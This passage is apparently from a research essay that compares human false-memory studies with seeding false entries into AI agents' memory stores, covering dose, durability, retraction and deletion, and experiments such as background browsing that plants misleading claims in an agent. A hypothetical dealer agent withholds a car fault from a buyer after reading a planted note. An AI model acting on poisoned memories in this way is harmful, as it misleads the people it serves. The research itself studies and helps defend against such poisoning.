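Figures from Drouin and colleagues allow a rough check on how much the real experiences matter. About 38 of the 123 participants described a similar real experience, including 22 of the 43 with a false memory. The coders thus found a false memory in 58% of the people with a similar experience and in 25% of the others (21 of 85). Both sides can explain this gap, since a real experience could supply material for a false memory or lead a coder to see one that isn't there. But leaving out all 38 people still gives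 a rate of 25%, and the rest of the fall to 4% comes mainly from requiring more detail and the participant's own agreement.

Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, point out that neither side's coding was very reliable. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between coders, is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Researchers usually want at least 0.7 or 0.8, but kappa fell as low as 0.60 for Murphy's team and 0.49 for Andrews and Brewin. Szojka and colleagues also argue that better agreement wouldn't settle the dispute, because coders can apply a rule consistently even if it doesn't capture what remembering is.

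The competing figures measure different things. About 35% of participants seemed to a trained reader to remember at least part of the event, and 14% thought they did. An estimated 4% adopted a substantial part of the suggested story without having had a similar experience. For memory seeding, the most relevant figure may be the 66% who either remembered the event or believed it happened, because a belief about the past can guide a decision without any feeling of remembering.

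### One account under four rules

An example shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose the false story is that a girl of five got lost in a department store called Hartley's, cried, and got back to her mother with an elderly woman's help. The following transcript is invented:

> "I can sort of see the toy floor, and there's a woman with grey hair and a blue coat. I remember she was kind to me. It must have been Hartley's, because we always went there. I suppose Mum was frantic. I did get lost on a beach once, so I might be mixing the two up."

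At the end, the interviewer asks whether she remembers getting lost in Hartley's. She says no, but she is sure it happened, because her mother said so.

| Rule | What decides the case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | She remembers one feature of the event, the kind woman | Partial false memory |
| Scoboria and colleagues | She accepts the story and adds details and images, but finally denies remembering it | No false memory |
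| Andrews and Brewin | She clearly recalls only one of the six core details, and she has a real experience of getting lost | No false memory |
| Her own answer | She believes it but doesn't remember it | False belief only |

If she had answered "yes, I think so" to the last question, her account would probably have counted as a full false memory under Scoboria and colleagues' rule, even with nothing else in it changed.

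### Crimes that nobody committed

In 2015 Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported a far higher rate for a far more serious event. According to Drouin and colleagues, Shaw and Porter told half of their 60 students that, between the ages of 11 and 14, they had committed a theft or an assault that brought them into contact with the police. Over three interviews, the researchers claimed to have solid evidence, left long silences, applied social pressure and had the students picture the scene. They concluded that 21 of these 30 students (70%) developed rich false memories of the crime.

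Shaw and Porter counted a student as having a false memory if the student gave at least ten details, including where the event took place and who was there, and said afterwards that they had believed it really happened. A student who believed the interviewer and guessed at length could meet these conditions without any sense of remembering. Wade and two other psychologists recoded the transcripts with two older schemes that separate belief from memory. The rate fell to 30% under one and 26% under the other, which was Scoboria and colleagues' rule. Another 43% had accepted the crime or pictured it without appearing to remember it. When Wade's team applied Shaw and Porter's rule, they got 70% again, so the difference came from how each rule defined a false memory.

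Wade argued for a stricter count in this case but against one in the dispute over the mall. The positions are compatible because Wade was defending the kind of coding that most of the field uses, which gave a figure of around 30% both times. If that figure is right, eight or nine of the 30 students came to remember a crime they had not committed, which is still disturbing.

A later meta-analysis of 30 implantation studies, some of them with children, estimated the chance of success at about one in two, but it relied on the original studies' own counts, including Shaw and Porter's. In the meta-analysis, guided imagery produced more false memories than asking people to think hard. The suggested event doesn't have to come from childhood. Murphy and colleagues cite work in which voters formed false memories of political campaigns, including one study that used invented news stories about Ireland's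 abortion referendum.

### Counting "susceptible" agents

Suppose a researcher tells the used-car dealer's agent about the lost sale of 14 March in 100 runs, and it accepts the story in 30 of them. Those runs are repeated measurements of one agent, so the result isn't comparable to the 30% that Scoboria and colleagues found among 423 different people. To estimate what share of agents is susceptible, the researcher would have to test many different ones, and the answer would depend heavily on which models and memory stores were in the sample.

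Murphy's participants each received only one false story, so the human rates don't show that 30% of people are susceptible by nature. Someone who came to remember the story may have been unusually suggestible, or the story may have fitted their childhood well. This is easier to test with agents, because a researcher can plant a different entry in each of twenty copies of the same agent and see whether all the copies accept their entries or only a few do.

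A more basic difference is that most people in an implantation study first search their memory for the event and find nothing, while a seeded agent finds the event in its notes, alongside records of what it really did. The 30% are people who came to remember the event despite that initial lack of a memory, which the agent doesn't have to overcome. The human rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will accept a seeded entry.

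A closer parallel would be a user telling the agent in conversation about a sale that isn't in its notes. The agent might reply that it has no record of the sale, or it might accept the story, add details and save it as its own experience. The memory products in Kwon's experiment did something like that last step when they turned a passing remark about Alice's promotion into an unqualified record.

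The disputes over coding do apply to agents. If a researcher reports that 40% of agents were susceptible, that could mean the agents repeated the planted event, called it true when asked, or acted on it. The same agent could pass one of these tests and fail another, as with the woman in Hartley's.

Two problems in the mall studies are easier to solve with agents. Murphy's team had to rely on a relative's word that nothing similar had happened, whereas a researcher with a complete log can search everything the agent has done. Murphy's study also had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 66% would have said without the suggestion that they must have got lost in a shop at some point. With agents, an unseeded copy can serve as the control.

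## How much suggestion does it take?

A single exposure to a claim is enough to make people believe it somewhat more, and further exposures add less and less. Language models vary much more. In one recent experiment, five exposures raised two models' truth ratings by about a point on a seven-point scale and didn't change another's at all. Dosage can also mean several different things:

| Kind of dose | In a human study | In a memory-bearing agent |
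|---|---|---|
| Repetitions of one claim | A statement appears several times | Several entries record the same event |
| Number of sessions | Interviews or tests take place weeks apart | The agent reads an entry in several sessions |
| Effort of imagining | The participant pictures the event | The agent writes out the event in detail |
| Share of the evidence that is false | One story in four is invented | Some fraction of the entries the agent reads are planted |

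These doses don't always increase together, especially in agents. A person in a third interview remembers something of the first two, but an agent with fixed weights that reads the same note in ten sessions gets the same dose each time, because the effect doesn't accumulate unless the agent writes new notes.

### Repeating a suggestion and imagining an event

In 1996, Maria Zaragoza and Karen Mitchell showed people a video and then asked them questions that mentioned some false details once and others three times. People were more likely to claim later that a detail had been in the video if the questions had mentioned it three times, although the repetition gave them no new evidence.

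Imagining an event can have a similar effect, which psychologists call imagination inflation. In an early experiment, people rated how confident they were that various childhood events had happened to them, imagined some of those events, and then rated them all again. Imagining an event raised their confidence that it had happened. *Imagination and Memory*, a review of this research, notes that the effect can occur even when people imagine an event only briefly and are under no overt social pressure.

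Researchers can't be sure what happened in a participant's childhood, so later studies used small actions in the laboratory. In *Imagination inflation for action events* (1998), Goff and Roediger had people listen to instructions such as "Break the toothpick". In some conditions, participants also performed the action or imagined performing it. Between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined various actions one, three or five times. A final test asked which actions had come up in the first session, and whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one. The more often people had imagined an action, the more likely they were to remember performing it when they hadn't, even if the first session had never mentioned it. *Creating bizarre false memories through imagination* (Thomas and Loftus, 2002) reported a similar rise among 210 participants, who also imagined odd actions such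 as sitting on dice.

However, imagining an action once can be enough to create a false memory of performing it. *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?* describes an experiment in which participants walked around a campus and performed or imagined actions. Two weeks later, some remembered performing actions they had imagined just once, including bizarre ones like the proposal in the title.

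These experiments don't separate effort from repetition, because someone who imagines an action five times has also come across it five times. The possible causes are even harder to separate in implantation studies. The 46.1% rate in the pooled data came from procedures that combined guided imagery with two other features. Murphy's team found more false memories at the second interview than in the booklets, but both time and further questioning could have contributed.

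The effort an agent puts into composing a memory affects later sessions only through the text it saves, unless the effort also changes the agent's weights. Suppose the used-car dealer's agent writes and saves a long, vivid account of the lost sale. If an experimenter pastes the same account into the memory of another copy of the agent, both copies will have exactly the same input in the next session.

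### Why the curve flattens

*Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977) asked people to rate how sure they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false, in three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated in every session. One of the false statements was that the capybara, a rodent, is the largest marsupial. Ratings moved toward "true" for the repeated statements, whether they were true or false, and stayed level for the others, a result known as the illusory truth effect.

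In that design each repetition also came in a new session. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) used many more repetitions and put them all in one session. In its second experiment, 57 people saw obscure facts (such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy) 1, 9, 18 or 27 times and rated how interesting they were. A week later they rated how true these and some new statements were, on a scale from 1 to 6. All the statements were true, so the experiment measured the effect of repetition on belief without misleading anyone.

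Hassan and Barber found that ratings followed a logarithmic curve more closely than a straight line. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the number of encounters adds the same amount. Fitting such a curve to the averages from this experiment gives roughly

$$T(n) = 3.84 + 0.23\,\log_2(n+1)$$

where $T$ is the truth rating and $n$ is the number of times a statement appeared in the first session. The added 1 counts the encounter during the rating itself. Going from one encounter to two adds 0.23 points. Going from 16 to 32 also adds 0.23, but it takes 16 more showings, so each one adds only about 0.014.

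| Times shown beforehand | Rating from the formula | Actual average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.84 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.07 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.60 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.82 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.95 | 4.87 |

The real ratings flattened even faster than the formula predicts. The first showing added 0.62 points, about half of the total rise, while the 18 showings after the ninth added only 0.09. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, with 51 people and up to nine showings, ratings rose by almost the same amount, 0.24 points per doubling, and the first showing again had the largest effect.

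It is less clear whether late repetitions have any effect. Hassan and Barber describe an earlier study in which people rated statements in six sessions. Belief rose reliably between the first and second sessions but not from one later session to the next, and the researchers concluded that further repetition has no effect. Hassan and Barber think it still increases belief, but that each increase is too small to detect. Their own data can't settle the question above nine showings, where none of the differences was statistically significant.

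Too much repetition may even reduce belief. In another study they describe, people read a newspaper interview in which the speaker claimed one, three, five or seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them, which made them trust the speaker and the claim less. Something similar could happen if an experimenter puts twenty copies of the gearbox story into an agent's notes, since the model might treat them as a mistake or a test.

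### How plausibility limits the dose

Repetition makes even absurd claims seem a little truer. Hassan and Barber cite work in which repetition had this effect on the statement that the earth is a perfect square. Udry and Barber (2024) also conclude in their review *The illusory truth effect* that repetition increases belief in claims that contradict what people already know.

The effect looks largest for claims that people are unsure about. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) attribute this to the way experiments measure belief, not to a mental barrier against implausible claims. For example, suppose people's private sense of how true a claim is follows a bell-shaped curve, and anyone above a threshold answers "true". Now suppose repetition raises everyone's sense of truth by 0.3 standard deviations. If 50% of people accepted the claim beforehand, 62% will accept it afterwards. If only 2% accepted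 it beforehand, 4% will. Repetition has the same effect on everyone's sense of truth, but 12 people in every hundred change their answer in the first case and only 2 in the second, because more people in the first case were already close to the threshold.

On this account, a given amount of repetition has less effect when a suggestion is less plausible, but no suggestion is too implausible for repetition to work. Whole invented events may be different. The gap between the results of the enema and school-prank studies suggests that a false memory of an implausible event is much harder to produce, although the two studies also used different interviewers.

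### Would a language model find repeated claims easier?

The usual explanation of the illusory truth effect is that people process repeated statements more easily and take the ease as a sign of truth, because the two often go together in everyday life. This fits the finding that people judge statements in easy-to-read type to be truer even without repetition. The details are still disputed. According to *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, repetition can also make information seem more fake, depending on the context in which people judge it. That is hard to explain if ease simply makes everything seem better.

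A language model may not share this mechanism. It does much the same computation for each word whether or not the sentence has appeared before, and plain text has no typeface to make it easier or harder to process. Repetition does make the next words easier for a model to predict, which might affect its judgements of truth. A model could also have learned the human habit from its training text, or it could treat five mentions as five pieces of evidence. None of these mechanisms would necessarily produce the human curve, and depending on their training, some models could respond to repetition while others ignore it.

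### Five exposures and four models

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested four small models: Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five news feeds of four posts each. One post appeared in all five feeds and the other 15 appeared once. The model could reshare each post, comment on it or do nothing. It then rated four claims from 1 to 7: the repeated claim and three new ones. The feeds stayed in its context throughout.

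The claims came from a list of 100 that an earlier research team had written and not put online, which makes it less likely that the models had met them in training. They included "Ladybirds can start fires" and "Trains dream of being planes". In separate runs the models rated how true, important, interesting or cheerful each claim was. Bouleimen and colleagues wanted to tell the illusory truth effect apart from the mere exposure effect, in which familiarity raises ratings of every kind. They varied the surrounding posts ten ways for each claim, ran each version three times and tested the three open models at two settings of randomness, which gave 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated claims than new ones:

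| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Cheerfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues interpret these results as four patterns. Gemma showed an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. Qwen showed mere exposure, because all its ratings rose and importance rose most. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano showed no reliable change in truth or importance ratings and rated repeated claims as less interesting. The difference between Gemma and Qwen matters less for memory seeding than it might seem from the labels, because both models' truth ratings for repeated claims rose by about one point.

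Gemma also differed from people in that repetition most raised its ratings of the claims it had rated least true, whereas in people uncertain claims gain the most. On the line Bouleimen and colleagues fitted, a claim Gemma rated 2 when new would rise to about 3.6 after repetition, while a claim rated 6 would barely move. The result hardly changed when the researchers left out the highest-rated claims, so limited room to rise at the top of the scale doesn't explain it.

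The experiment compares five exposures with none, so it can't show whether one would have been enough. Repetition may also not be the only cause, because a model could have reshared the repeated post several times before rating it, so its context might include its own apparent endorsements. The choice of surrounding posts accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the choice of claim. An agent's genuine notes could matter just as much to how it treats a planted one, so experimenters should vary those too.

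Repeated runs of the same prompt gave almost identical ratings, even at the higher randomness setting, so the 336,000 ratings contain much less information than 336,000 independent ratings would. All four models are far less capable than the strongest current ones. But the gap between GPT-5-nano and Qwen is large enough to rule out the idea that one dose curve fits all language models.

### When one memory in four is enough

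Human studies provide little evidence on how the share of false information affects whether people form false memories. The road-sign experiment had one misleading question among 20, the chatbot experiment had five among 25, and the mall studies had one false story in four. None of these experiments varied the share.

Dabas and colleagues varied the amount of suggestion in their experiment on irrelevant preferences and tool settings, using biased memories rather than false ones. The memories concerned a user's private life, such as a habit of skimming novels, while the tasks were professional. They call the resulting shift towards worse settings "tool drift". In one scenario, an agent merging product catalogues had three important settings. With no memories, it chose comprehensive validation, a deep search for duplicates and a backup snapshot. With memories of an impatient user, it chose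 quick validation and a shallower search but kept the backup.

More generally, if $P^*$ is the set of important settings and $D$ is the set of those that got worse than they were with no memories, then

$$r = \frac{|D|}{|P^*|}, \qquad \text{drift} = r_{\text{biased}} - r_{\text{neutral}}$$

The neutral memories were mundane facts of similar length and format, so subtracting their rate removes the effect of having any memories at all. The biased rate was far above the neutral one in all eight models, ranging from 0.38 in Llama-3.3-70B to 0.83 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are worst-case figures, because Dabas and colleagues had another model revise each scenario over four attempts to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2.

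A test of dose kept the number of memories fixed and varied how many were biased, using only the 21 scenarios about impatience and two models. With no biased memories, both models had a rate of 0.07. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose to 0.88 when a quarter of the memories were biased and was 0.89 when all of them were. GPT-5.4's rate rose gradually, reaching 0.31 when all the memories were biased. The main experiment gave a rate of 0.48 for the same model and trait with fully biased memories, so the height of the GPT-5.4 curve is uncertain, but its shape is clearly different from Gemini's. The full sets held only five or six memories, so a quarter was probably just one or two.

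The wording of the memories mattered as well as their number. Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios so that the memories no longer shared words with the task or the tool's settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift, but GPT-5.4 kept only 41%. For GPT-5.4, one memory that happens to contain a word like "quick" may therefore have more effect than several that don't. The agents may also have been trying to please an impatient user, in which case the drift would be compliance rather than a change in values.

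### Can a human curve predict an agent's?

We can't predict an agent's dose curve from a human one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's response to biased memories rises early and then flattens, somewhat like the human response to repetition, but the two curves measure different kinds of dose, and GPT-5.4's curve has a different shape. Even for the same kind of dose, the human gain of about 0.6 points from a first exposure wouldn't have predicted that five exposures would move Qwen by a point and GPT-5-nano not at all.

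The human studies are more useful for choosing which doses to test. Most of the effect may come from the first entry or two, so an experimenter should test 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 copies of an entry rather than 0, 10, 20 and 30. The number of planted entries and their share of the total also need separate tests, because adding planted entries to a fixed set of notes changes both. One series could keep the share constant by adding genuine notes along with the planted ones, and another could keep the number of planted entries constant while adding only genuine notes.

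The share of planted material should be measured against what the model reads. The dealer's agent has one planted note among 41, or about 2%, but the search step retrieves three notes, including the planted one, so a third of what reaches the context is planted. The effect of a given share also depends on the outcome. In Zou's nightly rewriting, wrong details clearly damaged recall only when they affected 40% of the turns, whereas a share of one quarter was enough to push Gemini 3.1 Pro's tool settings almost as far as they would go.

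The largest dose of seeded memories may not change a model's values the most. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis in which people's liking for something rose over about 62 exposures and then fell. If heavy repetition makes a model discount a story, a memory store filled with copies of it could change the model's values less than two well-worded entries would, and an experimenter who tested only the largest dose would set the upper bound on value change too low. The experimenter therefore has to increase the dose until the effect levels off or starts to fall, and repeat the series for each new model.

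## How long do planted memories last, and can they be withdrawn?

In people, planted memories can last for a year and a half or longer, but most people stop believing them once someone carefully explains that they are false. A planted entry in an agent's memory doesn't weaken with time, and it can keep its full effect until something deletes it, rewrites it or keeps it out of the context. Deleting the entry can restore the agent's earlier state exactly, which no debriefing can do for a person, but only if the agent hasn't written new notes influenced by the entry.

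### A year and a half later

In *Brief Exposure to Misinformation Can Lead to Long-Term False Memories* (2012), Zhu, Chen and colleagues misled 342 people about events in two sets of slides and tested them again 18 months later. About half of the false memories had persisted, the same proportion as for true memories.

Scientific American's *How Long Will a Lie Last?* describes the procedure. One set of slides showed a man breaking into a car, and the other showed a man stealing a girl's wallet. Participants then read accounts that got 12 key slides wrong. If the thief had hidden behind a tree, the account might put him behind a door. The test choices were the tree, the door and something new, such as a car. Eighteen months later, the researchers showed the slides again, pausing before each key slide to ask what came next.

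People chose the planted detail more often at the second test. Scientific American takes this as a sign that misinformation can grow stronger, but forgetting would produce some of the rise, because people who have forgotten a detail have to guess, and some will guess the planted one. The last column below shows the expected results if half of each kind of memory survived and people otherwise guessed evenly among three options. The figures for the new detail are what remains after subtracting the other two.

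| Answer | First test | 18 months later | Forgetting and guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True detail | 61% | 45% | 48% |
| Planted detail | 31% | 39% | 34% |
| New detail | 8% | 16% | 18% |

The planted detail did about five points better than this simple model predicts, perhaps because it was a more tempting guess than the new one.

False memories of personal experiences can last too. SADO's *False Memories Study* (2013), a summary from a public defender's office in Michigan, describes research on 249 Dutch soldiers who had served in Afghanistan. Two months after their deployment, the soldiers received false information about a missile strike on their base. Seven months later, 26% said they had experienced the strike, though none of them had reported it in the earlier interview.

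Other suggestions disappear. Peterson, Parsons and Dean (2004), in *Providing misleading and reinstatement information a year after it happened*, studied children who had gone to an emergency room with an injury. A year later, the children heard both accurate and misleading details about the injury. They repeated a few of the misleading details a week after that, and virtually none after another year. The suggestions had little effect to begin with, perhaps because an injury is hard to misremember.

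Outside the laboratory, people can believe a doubtful memory for much longer. *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them* surveyed 377 people, 106 of whom reported a memory that they had stopped believing. One remembered being chased by geese at a birthday party but suspected that the scene came from a television show. On average, the 106 people had believed these memories for nine years. Nobody can check how many of the remembered events really happened.

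### When people forget why they doubted a claim

A persuasive message that comes with a reason to distrust it, such as an unreliable source, can persuade people more later than it did at first. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the idea to news stories with warning labels. Readers gradually stop connecting the warning with the story, so the story becomes believable again.

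Suppose an article would move a reader's opinion by 3 points, but a warning about its author reduces that by 2.5, so the reader moves only half a point. A month later, the reader has forgotten part of the article, and its effect has faded to 2 points. The warning's effect has faded to half a point, so the reader's opinion is now 1.5 points from where it started, three times the original shift.

This picture fits a meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*. People became more persuaded over time when the arguments and the warning both had a strong impact at first. Both would be needed because the increase comes from persuasion that the arguments could produce but the warning initially suppressed. The increase was also larger when people were more able or motivated to think about the message, and when the warning came after the message.

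*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988), which reports 16 experiments, describes the sleeper effect as notoriously hard to obtain or replicate. When the effect does occur, the link between a claim and its source may not take weeks to weaken. *The continued influence effect and situation models* used a 45-minute delay filled with tasks such as arithmetic and reading. The researchers expected this to be long enough for the source's credibility to stop directly affecting readers' judgements.

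A retraction is a warning that comes after the message, so the order of message and warning matters when withdrawing a planted memory. A retraction that works at first may therefore need checking again later.

### Can people give up a false memory?

In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* (2021), Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues tried to remove false memories without telling people which events were false. The study had 52 participants, according to the news site Inverse. Participants' parents supplied two plausible false events, such as getting lost or running away, and two true ones. After three interviews, participants had formed false memories of 27% of the events suggested with mild pressure and 56% of those suggested with heavy pressure.

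The researchers then reminded participants that a memory can come from a photograph or a family story. Later, a new interviewer explained that repeated interviews can create false memories. The false-memory rates fell to about 15% and 25%, their levels at the first interview, while true memories were less affected. A 2025 replication also succeeded, according to the entry *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

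However, belief in the false event lasted longer than memory of it. In *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), about 60% of the heavily pressured group still accepted the false event after both techniques. A year later, long after participants had learned the truth, 5% had a false memory and about 25% still accepted or remembered the event.

Greene and colleagues tested an ordinary debriefing on the 123 participants in Murphy's repeat of the mall study. The interviewer explained that the research team had invented the story of getting lost, why they had done so, and how memory can go wrong. The share of participants who believed the story fell immediately from 52% to 7%. The share with a false memory of it fell more slowly, from 14% to 11% that day, and was 6% among the 101 people who answered a survey three days later.

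By then, only two people remembered the event and believed it had happened, and both seemed to be thinking of another time when they really had got lost. Four others remembered the event but didn't believe it had happened. The psychologist Jean Piaget had a memory of this kind. Long after his nanny admitted inventing the story, he could still picture a kidnapper attacking him when he was a small child.

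The two studies probably found different effects on belief because the researchers told people different things. Oeberst's participants learned that memories in general can mislead, so they still had their parents' word that the event had happened, whereas Greene's learned that the event itself was invented. A few of Greene's participants still found it too plausible to reject, including one who said that "it's just the whole scene, it makes sense". People with more vivid false memories were more likely to keep them. Some of the rest may never have had much of a false memory, since 17% said they had definitely or probably gone along with the interviewer. It is similarly unclear whether prisoners who recant after release had believed what they said or had only complied.

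A seeded agent reads a false record in its own notes. The closest human parallel is *Trained but still tricked*, a study by Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025). It asked people which of 20 childhood events they had experienced. A week later, the researchers told 294 participants that they had confirmed five of the events, though each person had denied one of the five. After participants also imagined the events, 18.4% reported believing or remembering the false one. The next day, half of all participants received training in telling apart things they had seen, heard and imagined. False reports rose in both groups, and the training made no difference.

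| Study and group | Measure | Before | After the attempt to undo it | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oeberst and colleagues, mild pressure | False memory | 27% | 15% | 5% after a year |
| Oeberst and colleagues, heavy pressure | False memory | 56% | 25% | 5% after a year |
| Greene and colleagues | False memory | 14% | 11% | 6% after three days |
| Greene and colleagues | False belief | 52% | 7% | 8% after three days |
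| Bücken and colleagues, trained | Either | 18.4% | 25.5% | Not tested |
| Bücken and colleagues, untrained | Either | 18.4% | 25.2% | Not tested |

The 5% figure covers both of Oeberst's groups combined. The training in Bücken's study may have failed because it gave people no reason to doubt what they thought were their own earlier answers. Telling an agent that notes can be wrong might fail for the same reason, whereas telling it which note is false gives it something specific to reject.

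### Corrections that people accept but don't use

People can accept that a claim was wrong and still reason from it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the flammable materials to explain features of the fire. As a real-world example, Greene and colleagues cite the many people who went on believing that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction although nobody found any.

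Studies of the warehouse story typically count how often people draw on the retracted detail, not how many still believe it, so the results don't fit in the table above. But they suggest why a full debriefing works better than a bare correction. Retracting the detail about flammable materials leaves the fire unexplained, and Johnson and Seifert found that people relied on that detail less when they were given another cause. Greene's debriefing filled a similar gap by explaining where the story of getting lost had come from.

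### Why a text entry lasts

A planted entry in a text file does not fade with time alone. It can lose its effect only if the file or the way the agent reads it changes, and some of those changes can make the effect stronger.

| What happens to the entry | Effect on later behaviour | Can the original return? |
|---|---|---|
| A newer note overwrites it | Ends, unless the new note keeps its lesson | Only from a backup or transcript |
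| A rewrite compresses it | Continues in a shorter and often blunter form | Only from a backup or transcript |
| The search step doesn't retrieve it | None on that task | Yes, whenever a task matches |
| It loses its source or qualifications | May increase | Only if another record kept them |

Suppose the used-car dealer's agent receives no letters about faulty cars for six months, and during that time the planted note about the gearbox has no effect. When a relevant letter arrives, the search step retrieves the note, and the agent reads exactly what it would have read on the first day. The number of sessions and rewrites an entry survives is therefore a better measure of its durability in an agent than the number of months.

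A rewrite could also produce something like the sleeper effect overnight. Kwon's results suggest that dropping a word like "probably" would make a claim more influential, while dropping the name of its source might matter less.

### What an agent keeps from background browsing

In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced false claims into an agent's long-term memory and then into a later session. They tested the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenClaw wakes at intervals to check sources such as email and news feeds. The material it reads enters the same context as its conversation with the user, but the user may never see that material.

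The experiments took place on a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents. The agent came across a misleading post about software, investments or academic papers while browsing in the background. It then did ordinary tasks for its user. In most conditions, the user ended by asking it to save what it had learned. A fresh session tested whether the false claim affected the agent's advice.

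In one experiment, the agent read only the misleading post. In another, it browsed a feed in which one post in 20 was misleading.

| User's request to save | Misleading post alone: saved | Misleading post alone: affected later advice | One post in 20: saved | One post in 20: affected later advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
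| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Explicit request to review the session | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

The 91% and 76% figures are maximums, measured with the strongest request to save, nothing competing with the post, and no web search in the later session. With web search, the 76% fell to 42%. The more realistic feed reduced both figures much more, but dilution may not be the only reason, because the software also trims old material from the context.

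Saving a false claim didn't always lead the agent to give misleading advice. The study used nine false claims and five agent personalities, and its percentages fit 45 runs per condition. If so, under the strongest request, the agent saved the lone post in 41 runs and went on to give misleading advice in 34. In the mixed feed, it saved the post in 13 runs and gave misleading advice in 8.

These results show that a false claim can carry over from one session to the next. They don't show how long it would last, because the agent faced only one test, soon after it saved the claim. A fix proposed in February 2026 would remove some background activity from OpenClaw's session record, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it would leave the underlying problem of the shared context. They also liken the results to the sleeper effect, because a claim from a stranger's post can return later as the agent's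 own knowledge. They didn't test this likeness, which would require comparing saved claims that kept their source with claims that lost it.

### When a model hears that its evidence is withdrawn

An experimenter could leave the planted entry in place and tell the agent that it is false. The agent's model then has to stop relying on the entry while keeping whatever its other evidence still supports. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this in ten models whose weights anyone can download, the largest of which had 32 billion weights.

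In the simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose B has priority, so the model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. If B also has the highest score, B is still the right answer. Otherwise the model should switch to someone else. In symbols, if the model starts with evidence $E_0$ and the researchers withdraw the part $R$, the right answer depends only on

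$$E_1 = E_0 \setminus R$$

which is everything in $E_0$ except $R$. Withdrawing a statement doesn't assert its opposite, and it says nothing against the conclusion that the statement supported.

Every model answered correctly before the retraction. Afterwards, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same. Letting the models write out brief reasoning raised accuracy on the unchanged answers to 74.5%. Some of that reasoning treated the candidate as disqualified when it had only lost priority. Models also dropped too many correct answers in two tests of logic, but in a test of tracking changes in a story, they did worse when the answer should have changed.

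Telling the models to review the remaining evidence added only 3.2 points on average in the cases where the answer should stay the same. Further training on the task helped much more, but the benefit carried over unevenly to other tasks.

On the simplest task, models made nearly the opposite error to the continued influence effect: they abandoned conclusions they still had good reason to hold, whereas people kept using a retracted detail. Human memory has a similar error, which Bücken and colleagues call the tainted truth effect: people who were never misled may report fewer true memories after a warning about misinformation. But the experiments tested retraction differently. Park and colleagues asked about the conclusion immediately after withdrawing its support, whereas Johnson and Seifert asked questions that people could answer using the old detail without noticing. A model could do well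 on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

All of this also took place within one conversation, where the model could read both the original statement and its withdrawal. An agent with a memory store may not see both. If the experimenter adds the note "The entry of 14 March is false", the search step could retrieve the March entry when the agent is handling a letter about gearboxes but miss the correction, which doesn't mention gearboxes. Putting the correction inside the false entry is safer, although a later rewrite could still separate the two.

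### What deletion leaves behind

People who are debriefed learn that a memory is false, but they may still have it, as Piaget did. Deleting an entry from an agent's memory store removes it, and an agent with fixed weights can't miss the entry or wonder whether the deletion was a trick.

A planted memory is hard to withdraw because the agent keeps writing new notes. Suppose that on 2 April, a buyer asks the dealer's agent about an estate car with a worn clutch. Because of the March note, the agent doesn't mention the clutch, and the buyer takes the car. The agent records: "2 April. Answered only what the buyer asked. Sold the same day." A later rewrite combines the two notes into a rule: "Buyers prefer short answers that keep to their questions." The experimenter then deletes the March entry, but the April note and the rule remain, and neither refers to the March entry.

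An unseeded copy of the agent shows how much of the effect remains. If $u$ is how often the unseeded copy mentions the fault in a car, $s$ how often the seeded agent does, and $d$ how often it does after the deletion, then the share of the effect left is

$$\frac{u - d}{u - s}$$

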